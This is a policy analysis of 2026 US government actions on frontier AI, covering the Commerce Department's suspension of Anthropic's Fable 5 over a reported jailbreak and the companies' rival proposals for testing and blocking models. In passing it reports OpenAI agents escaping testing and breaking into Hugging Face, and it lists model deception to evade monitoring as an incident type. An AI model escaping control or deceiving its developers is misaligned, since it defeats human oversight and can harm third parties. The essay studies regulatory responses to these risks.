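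The government has not published a comparable account. In a letter on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick for the tests behind his decision and asked whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job. So the most detailed technical account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the flaw was minor.

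### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and develop a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger. Such a framework could resolve the dispute, because a company can show a flaw is minor or fixed even if it can't promise there will never be another.

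Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for a vetted group, while the public still could not use the safer version. In a second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. This meant Anthropic only had to recognise an organisation and did not need to know the nationality of each person in it.

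Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards". He also reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

By the time the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Alongside the fix, Anthropic made four commitments:

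- Give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- Provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- Work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It did not say which of them, if any, the government had required in return for lifting the order, so another developer can't tell from this case what it would have to offer.

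The suspension lasted 18 days, from the order to its withdrawal, and hurt people who had no part in the dispute. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5, and several European politicians cited the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American AI. Glasswing partners lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software at a time when officials were worried about cyberattacks.

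### The OpenAI release

Officials also intervened in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, which credits The Information with the original report. Gizmodo also describes a call, less well established than the request, in which Lutnick advised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, against even a staggered launch until other agencies had approved it.

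About 20 companies took part in the preview, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The restrictions ended in early July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said that CAISI had tested the model and that OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

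The delay was nearly as long as Anthropic's suspension, but it did much less damage. Officials raised their concerns before the launch, so OpenAI did not have to take a working product away from its customers. This supports reviewing models before release, but it does not show that the delay was necessary, because neither OpenAI nor the government has explained what the extra testing found.

The request also divided the president's allies. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to the most advanced American models would depart from Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

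### Acting fast without a procedure

The June order showed that officials can stop a frontier model within hours if they have a power that takes effect immediately and the developer obeys. Fable 5 went offline less than five hours after the letter arrived and about a day after Jassy's call. In a real emergency, a company might dispute the evidence for longer than that.

The order was quick partly because officials skipped steps that a purpose-built law would probably require. Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, and that this letter had no interagency review. Anthropic had no published standard for how secure its safeguards had to be, and the government set itself no deadline for justifying or lifting the order. Anthropic could apply for licences, but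 there were no public criteria for getting them, and no tribunal existed to hear a quick appeal from a developer in its position.

The developer could have gone to court but chose to negotiate. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The legal theory behind the order therefore remains untested. An order that lasts a few weeks can do a great deal of commercial harm and still end before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

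The lack of a standard also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). That ruling concerned a different department and power, so it does not prove that Commerce acted out of hostility. Sacks also denied that the two disputes were connected. But if Commerce had published a test and applied it to several developers' models, outsiders could have checked whether it treated Anthropic like its rivals.

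In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government lacked both a standard process and proportionate remedies. A better-designed power might have let officials order a fix by a certain date, or limit the model to verified organisations while Anthropic worked on the fix. Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay asking for a power to block models, along with protection against arbitrary decisions.

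One case can't show how often officials would use such a power well. Nobody knows whether attackers would have exploited the bypass if Fable 5 had stayed online, and a suspension that prevents an attack looks much like an unnecessary one. The order also recalled a model already in use, which is a harder decision than holding back a new one.

The suspension order's effect on other developers may last longer than the suspension itself. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau can restrict a model's spread when its developer stays outside the voluntary process in the June executive order. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that the suspension order would make laboratories less open with the government about their models. Anthropic responded by promising officials more access, but it was trying to get its best models back at the time.

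## What has Anthropic proposed?

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a policy framework, a draft bill and a set of principles for legislation. All three would let the government block a dangerous model. They differ on what officials would have to show first, whether the power covers models that a company uses only in-house, and how much freedom states would keep to make their own rules.

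### The framework of June 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly asked for transparency. It supported bills in California, New York and Illinois that made developers disclose their safety practices, but didn't seek more because it thought the risks were still too unclear for precise rules, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly. He now considered disclosure inadequate, citing the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. He wanted qualified third parties to test the most capable models, and an agency with the power to block or withdraw them.

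Anthropic set out the details in a longer document, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which it released with the essay. The company wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government and said it was more confident in some parts than in others.

The framework would cover developers that build models requiring more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations to train, as long as they also meet a financial test. A developer meets it if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly research and development spending on AI is above $1 billion. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Running without a break, 10,000 chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁵.

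The financial test exempts universities and most start-ups, but a small company with an unusually efficient method could also build a dangerous model without any obligation to the government. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for dangerous models to fall, so it suggested that lawmakers might later switch to a threshold based on what a model can do. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

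Developers would have to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research and development. The first three also appear in other proposals. Anthropic added the fourth because AI systems that speed up research could bring on the other dangers sooner or make them worse.

The company would publish the results in several documents. A safety framework would explain how the company evaluates each risk and makes decisions about its models, and the company would have to certify every year that it had followed the framework. A system card would accompany the general release of any model that is materially more capable than the company's earlier ones, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. At least every six months, the company would publish a risk report covering its models as a group. Anthropic's standard for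 these reports is that a reader of the public version should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who knows everything the company knows.

Developers would have 15 days to tell the government about a critical safety incident. Such incidents include the theft of a model's trained parameters, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An escape like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, would probably count only if someone was hurt or the agents had deceived OpenAI.

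Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models and question the developer, then publish a review, noting where it disagrees. It would have to withhold trade secrets and national security information, but the developer could not otherwise stop it from publishing criticism. Developers who choose their own evaluators will be tempted to pick lenient ones, so Anthropic suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best of them in high-stakes cases. Anthropic acknowledged that there are too few qualified evaluators today and hoped that a government agency could eventually do the work.

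The second half of the framework covers society's defences, such as screening orders for synthetic genes and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, describes these defences as less developed for loss of control and automated research. Restrictions on developers therefore matter more for those two risks, because society's defences are weaker if a model gets out.

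### When officials could act under the framework

Anthropic did not settle on one design for the power to block. It gave lawmakers a range of options that they could combine, and said they could start with a lighter version and strengthen it later. In the option it described most fully, an agency would read the system cards, risk reports and independent reviews, and could act if it found any of four violations:

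1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with their safeguards.

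The agency could then fine the developer for deploying models with inadequate protection, and could bar it from deploying further covered models until it corrects the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict a model that customers already use.

Anthropic paired these remedies with three possible safeguards against overreach:

- **Court enforcement.** The agency would have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing it. If a catastrophe were imminent, it might get a temporary order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
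- **Limited discretion.** The agency could act only on the listed violations and never on its own assessment of a model's risk.
- **Equal treatment and review.** The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and a developer could challenge a remedy through a fast-track court process.

The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 had none of these safeguards.

Amodei offered the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for the new system, but the comparison is misleading. The agency requires approval for new types of aircraft, whereas Anthropic's framework provides for stop orders based on assessments that the developer and its evaluator have already published.

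The framework may not guarantee that officials can examine a model before its public release. The system card is due when the developer deploys the model, and the framework sets no interval between the two. The evaluator's required review covers the latest risk report, which may be almost six months old. An agency could therefore first learn of an alarming test result on launch day, unless the developer had volunteered it earlier. Anthropic describes the power as one to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, but fining a company for one model or delaying its next one is better described as deterrence.

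A developer is unlikely to publish a finding that its own model poses a significant risk of catastrophe and then release it anyway, so the fourth violation would usually require an outside evaluator to contradict the company in public. If lawmakers also adopted the limit on discretion, government scientists who thought a model was dangerous could not act on that belief unless a government body had done the evaluation. Otherwise, they would have to show that the evaluation was missing, biased or rushed.

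In the Fable 5 case, officials acted on a report from Amazon, which was neither the model's developer nor its appointed evaluator. With limited discretion, they would have had to send the report to the evaluator and wait for a finding. That would have protected Anthropic from a hasty order but left Fable 5 online in the meantime.

### The draft bill of October 2026

Over the summer Anthropic became more specific about the powers it would accept. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relayed a report by the political newsletter Punchbowl, Anthropic held up a bipartisan Senate bill in July because it wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something.

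On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own bill. Like the framework, the draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. It turns the framework's enforcement options into one procedure, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes.

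Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If an evaluator found an "imminent enumerated risk", it would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Commerce could then ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

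The judge could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The reported triggers do not include automated research, which was the fourth risk category in June.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the October bill represents the proposals in the June framework. It does so in the duties it would place on developers, and its court procedure was one of the options in the framework. But its test for blocking a model is much narrower, because it requires an imminent risk of catastrophe. Under the June framework, a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a significant risk of catastrophe with no particular date could be enough to hold up a company's next model.

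Anthropic had already recommended in June that Congress define catastrophic risk as California does in SB 53, its frontier AI law, so the figures of 50 people and $1 billion are a smaller change than they seem. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that the October draft mirrors that law's language. California uses the definition to decide which risks developers must assess and report, while Anthropic's draft would use similar language, with the word "imminent" added, to decide when a court may stop a model.

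The word "imminent" could exclude some of the dangers the bill names. Suppose an evaluator finds a model can guide a biology graduate through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The graduate might still need a year to obtain materials and get the procedure to work. Commerce could argue that the risk becomes imminent when the model goes on sale, because nobody can take the knowledge back afterwards. The developer could reply that no attack is close. Unless the bill defines the term, a judge would have to choose between these readings.

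The imminence requirement also fits awkwardly with the procedure. The draft would let officials act only on dangers where days might matter, but they would first have to persuade a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders quickly, so this need not take weeks. But the 72-hour limit starts only when the evaluator completes its assessment, so Commerce might not hear for some time about a strong warning sign found early in a long review.

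In June, Commerce stopped Fable 5 with a letter. Had the draft been law, the department would have had to put Amazon's findings before a judge and explain how the bypass could lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It might well have failed, given Anthropic's evidence that much weaker models could produce the same demonstration.

### The principles of November 2026

In September, Amodei argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He asked companies to give evaluators the kind of access employees have, and asked democratic governments and the industry to manage the pace of AI together. The October draft, as reported, did not address the pace of development.

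In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned this argument into five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the whole industry. He presented them as an early outline, and they are less precise than a bill.

The first principle would move the earliest check from release to training. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to report serious incidents publicly. The Russian news agency Prime gives a detailed account in *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026).

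Next, government bodies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests on models for loss of control, cyberattacks and other threats to national security. They would also attack the developer's defences to see how well it protects its models and algorithms from theft. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the government could block its commercial release, its training or its use inside the company.

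Embedded evaluators would be based inside the company and check whether its safety measures are adequate and work as claimed. They could be government employees or staff of licensed private organisations. Amodei pointed to bank supervision as a precedent, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. A constantly present evaluator could notice a problem while a model is still in training, whereas the June evaluator mainly reviews a report the developer has already written.

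The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. Amodei wants to prevent the full form, in which humans take no part. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a model with substantially greater capabilities to improve future models, and an authority could extend the wait considerably. If the period began when training ended, a model completed on 1 March could not help build its successor until 30 May under a 90-day rule. The wait would give people time to study the model before it influenced the next one.

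Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. These steps show that a company can tolerate some delay, but lawmakers can learn little from a 14-day wait about one four to six times as long.

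Amodei described two ways to control the industry's pace. Lawmakers could cap the computing power companies use for AI research and development, or bar models that pass certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. A cap would impose the same limit on careful and careless developers. But officials can already count chips and computing hours, whereas to use thresholds they would still have to agree on how to measure a dangerous capability and what safeguards match it.

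### What changed on internal use and state law

The table compares the proposals on the points where they differ most.

| | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a block | Missing or poor assessments, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk to society, or capabilities that outrun safeguards |
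| Who stops the model | An agency, directly or through a court | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government, by a procedure still to be drafted |
| Internal use | Developers report on riskier in-house models | No agency but Commerce may seek to halt it | Assessment beforehand, and a power to block |
| Automated research | One of four risk categories | Not a reported trigger | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
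| State law | Stays unless Congress passes a strong federal regime | Gives way on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Mostly free to go further |

For internal use, the June framework mainly requires disclosure. A company's six-monthly risk report must cover any in-house model substantially riskier than those it sells. But the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", and the remedies are fines and limits on deployment. The framework sometimes uses "deploy" to include in-house use, so an agency might argue that it could restrict an internal model, but it would have no clear power to halt the training of one.

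The October draft is less clear on this point. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, it would let the government block a model's "release or use", which could include use by its developer. It would also expressly bar every agency except Commerce from suspending internal use. That would protect a company from competing orders, but the NSA could not order a pause if it saw an internal model starting to misbehave. It would have to convince Commerce to go to court.

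By November, Amodei wanted models assessed before internal training and use, with a power to block both. This is a substantial change, and the July break-in at Hugging Face is a good argument for it, because the agents responsible escaped while OpenAI was still testing them. Researchers had warned for some time that companies use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. If the power to block began only at release, companies would decide for themselves how to handle the riskiest period.

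Anthropic changed its position on state law twice. In June it said that Congress should not displace state law unless a federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it said, federal law should replace state law only for the specific functions it covers, such as testing for catastrophic risk. States would keep control of subjects like child safety, and complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

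The October draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical incident reporting. The draft covers these functions itself, so the override fits the June idea of narrow preemption. It is doubtful that the draft is strong enough to meet Anthropic's own condition, because it drops automated research as a reason to act and allows a block only for imminent danger. Anthropic could answer that its June enforcement provisions were options and that the draft falls within them, but it can hardly call the draft the strongest combination of those options.

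In November Amodei wrote that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. If Congress followed that advice, California could keep stricter audit rules than the federal ones, which the October draft would apparently not allow. His position still leaves room for federal law to preempt state law in some areas, and he has not published a revised bill that shows which ones. He also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

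### Is the power too narrow?

Criticism of the October draft focused on its trigger. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people or cause slightly less than $1 billion in damage, and that harms such as AI-powered fraud would not count. Gold's *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) describes how the leak put a company with a reputation for caution on the defensive.

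This objection is partly overstated. The threshold governs when a court may stop a model, while the duties to test, publish and report incidents would apply to covered developers regardless. Criminal and consumer law already deal with fraud, so a law on catastrophes does not have to. A high threshold makes sense for a measure as drastic as taking a product away from all its users.

The objection is stronger if the only options are publishing a bad result and full suspension. A model that could plausibly cause 20 deaths would justify at least a milder order. The June framework included fines and partial restrictions, which could suit such a case, but the reported October enforcement consists mainly of suspension by a judge.

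Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power might still have applied, because the test is what a model could foreseeably do. But officials would be asking a judge to predict a disaster larger than any AI has caused so far, with few past cases for comparison.

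Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, viewed the draft more favourably. He called it "pretty reasonable" and said it offered more than other frontier developers had, though it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

The November principles address some of these complaints, since a risk need not be imminent or reach a fixed number of casualties to count as unacceptable. A different criticism is that companies could meet the requirements without becoming much safer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company could not game. He points out that Anthropic already keeps two safety documents, one written to comply with California's law and another used to make its own decisions. He also notes that the major developers already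 test their models, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model that fails testing, but the principles don't specify which results would make a risk unacceptable, leaving that to future legislation. Embedded evaluators could make gaming harder because they would see how a company reaches its decisions as well as what it writes down. Mowshowitz doubts that these evaluators have received the full access that companies promised, since even a well-meaning developer has trade secrets to protect. The legal right of access that Amodei proposes would help with that problem more than another voluntary promise.

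Amodei's preferred way of pacing the industry depends on capability thresholds, and he concedes that the measures for them are still in development. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, argues in Business Standard that nobody can enforce a block based on these thresholds until the measures exist. He is probably right, but Congress could adopt other parts of the proposal now, such as requiring risk assessments and embedded evaluators. It could also set a waiting period, although it would still need a rule for deciding which new models are capable enough to be subject to it.

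### Is the power too broad?

Other critics worry more about the officials than about the models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He complained that Amodei devotes pages to making AI behave well but none to making sure that the people with the power to stop it also behave well.

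Le Pogam's criticism is a poor description of Anthropic's earlier proposals, since the June framework lists safeguards against overreach and the October draft gives the final decision to a judge. It fits the November principles better. "Unacceptable risk" gives officials far more discretion than a threshold of 50 casualties. Their power would also extend to training, the stage outsiders can see least, so outsiders would struggle to tell a justified order from a vindictive one. An authority that could considerably lengthen the 60 to 90 day wait could also hold one company back while its rivals moved ahead. Amodei could meet much of this objection by adding the June safeguards to the November powers, especially the duty to treat equally capable models alike.

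Some politicians think no such system would be enough. Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). From that point of view, waiting periods and thresholds only determine how soon companies build AI that they should not build at all.

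Amodei replied to this kind of argument in the essay. He considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show whether his disagreement with those who want a halt is mostly about whether China would take part, or rests on his confidence that companies can build these systems safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation in the essay for that confidence.

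## What do the other developers want, and whose interests would binding review serve?

OpenAI wants Congress to require government testing, but its most detailed proposal lets the developer decide whether to release a model. The head of Google DeepMind would go further and eventually keep any frontier model that fails a review off the American market. Large developers stand to gain from such rules. Critics disagree about whether they would gain by burdening smaller rivals or by getting weaker rules than Congress might otherwise write.

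### OpenAI: compulsory tests without a veto

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. But by June 2026 he was urging lawmakers to reject approvals before release and fund the Commerce Department's testing instead, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

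OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint dated 2 June 2026, proposes that Congress establish CAISI permanently in law and give it more money, access to classified computers and freedom to hire quickly. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to put their most capable models through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test a model's safeguards as well as its abilities and could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy the model, and would publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them.

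A company could therefore release a model against CAISI's advice if it did so openly. If the centre missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the company could release the model without advice. OpenAI gave no date for the centre to be ready, and on the centre's present budget, compulsory testing could be a long way off.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that OpenAI's blueprint, in sharp contrast to Anthropic's framework, does not include a veto. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks what would happen if an evaluation came back "flashing red". He expects that the president and the security agencies would act whether or not a law authorised them to, and that the major laboratories would understand and comply. The order against Fable 5 later that month fits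 his prediction, so if the law leaves out a veto, officials may simply improvise one.

On 9 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). But he cited the June blueprint as the path to a federal law, so he did not withdraw the company's objection to a veto. The same month OpenAI endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

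OpenAI's language changed after the midterm elections. On 4 November Lehane called for mechanisms to restrict or shut down potentially dangerous systems, as Jolyen reports in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would loosen as confidence in safety grew. Companies would have to prove at each new level of capability that their safeguards were adequate. The two men proposed no way to enforce the limits, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. OpenAI now accepts that a dangerous system may have to be stopped, but it has not settled in these texts who should make that decision.

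OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework covers the same risks. Until then, it supports similar state laws that Congress could later copy, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". In July, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. In September, he endorsed four California bills, some of which he acknowledged OpenAI had not endorsed before. Two of the four concern assessors and auditors of AI systems.

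Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that Brockman also helps fund a super PAC, a political committee with no spending limit, that seeks to preempt state AI laws. His donations are not company policy, but OpenAI's blueprint also ends in preemption, so it matters whether states would lose their powers before Congress had passed a strong law.

### Google DeepMind: a pass before release

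In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The AI industry would mostly fund it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, according to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

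The later stage, an approval regime, would give the reviewer far more power than OpenAI would give CAISI, and more than officials would have under Anthropic's June framework, which lets a release go ahead unless they act. But the companies under review would supply most of the reviewer's budget. Federal oversight and independent board members could limit the companies' influence, depending on who appoints the members and whether the companies can cut funding after an unfavorable review.

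ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* casts doubt on whether foreign developers would submit to an American body, since the only incentive Hassabis offers them is access to the American market. That access would matter much more to a company that sells in America than to one that publishes its model's parameters from abroad.

Altman called the plan "thoughtful" and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called it "a good starting point for discussions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Neither remark commits a company to accepting a rule that models must pass review before release. Hassabis presented the plan himself, on social media and in a blog post, so it is weaker evidence of what Google would accept in a bill than a formal company submission.

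### Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Meta, Nvidia and xAI's owner signed the White House accord. These commitments show support for some kind of testing, but a company can accept voluntary testing and still oppose a mandatory review that could block its product. In December the Associated Press reported that it was unclear how much oversight the leading companies would accept (CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

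xAI has fought one state law in court. It sued over Colorado's statute on high-risk AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit* (2026). That statute concerns uses of AI such as hiring decisions, so the lawsuit is weak evidence of xAI's views on testing for weapons or hacking.

Nvidia's interest is different because it mainly sells the chips other companies use to train their models. A law that let officials halt training could reduce demand for those chips. This is an inference from its business, and Nvidia may have other reasons for any position it takes in Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of resisting meaningful regulation, but her accusation doesn't establish what the company's policy is.

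The table sets the OpenAI and DeepMind proposals beside Anthropic's most recent one.

| | Mandatory testing | Power to block | Who decides | Preemption of state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | Rejected in June; unspecified shutdown mechanisms in November | The developer, under the June blueprint | Yes, for the same frontier risks |
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | Voluntary first, compulsory later | Yes, at the compulsory stage | An industry-funded standards body | No position found |
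| Anthropic (November) | Yes | Yes | The government | Limited; states mostly free to go further |

### Could only the largest companies afford the rules?

In 2025, OpenAI argued for fewer state requirements, writing to California's governor that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". A year later it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against, by making developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. OpenAI had blamed its own new safeguards for "great cost and delays to frontier research".

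Darren Kimura, head of the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Fortune that such requirements could become a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Complying would require staff, monitoring technology and review committees, which a younger company would struggle to afford. But Kimura also thinks the protections may be necessary, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The requirements could therefore be good policy even if they help OpenAI commercially.

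Anthropic faces the same suspicion. When Amodei called in June for the government to have the power to block models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that he wanted strict rules to lock in his company's dominance.

The revenue thresholds are a good answer to the simplest version of the charge. SB 53 requires companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. A bipartisan House discussion draft from June uses a similar threshold for its main duties. The draft would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The direct costs would fall on these incumbents, which would have to hire auditors every six months, while a start-up earning $50 million would not have to hire them at all.

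A growing challenger faces a less direct problem, because fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year regardless of a company's size, it would take 4% of revenue at a company that has just reached $500 million, and 0.04% at one earning $50 billion. Fines can also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. The House draft allows up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), so a single violation lasting 30 days could cost the smaller company 6% of its annual revenue. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by phasing in the duties or paying for some of the tests.

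The standards body Hassabis proposes would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models, so start-ups would be exempt only while their models fell short. That makes sense for safety, because a model that can design a weapon is dangerous whoever built it. But a small company with an unusually good model would face the same review as Google. A revenue threshold would spare that company but leave its model unexamined. OpenAI wants rules based on capability that apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", but it has not explained whether they would cover a poorly funded company that reaches the frontier.

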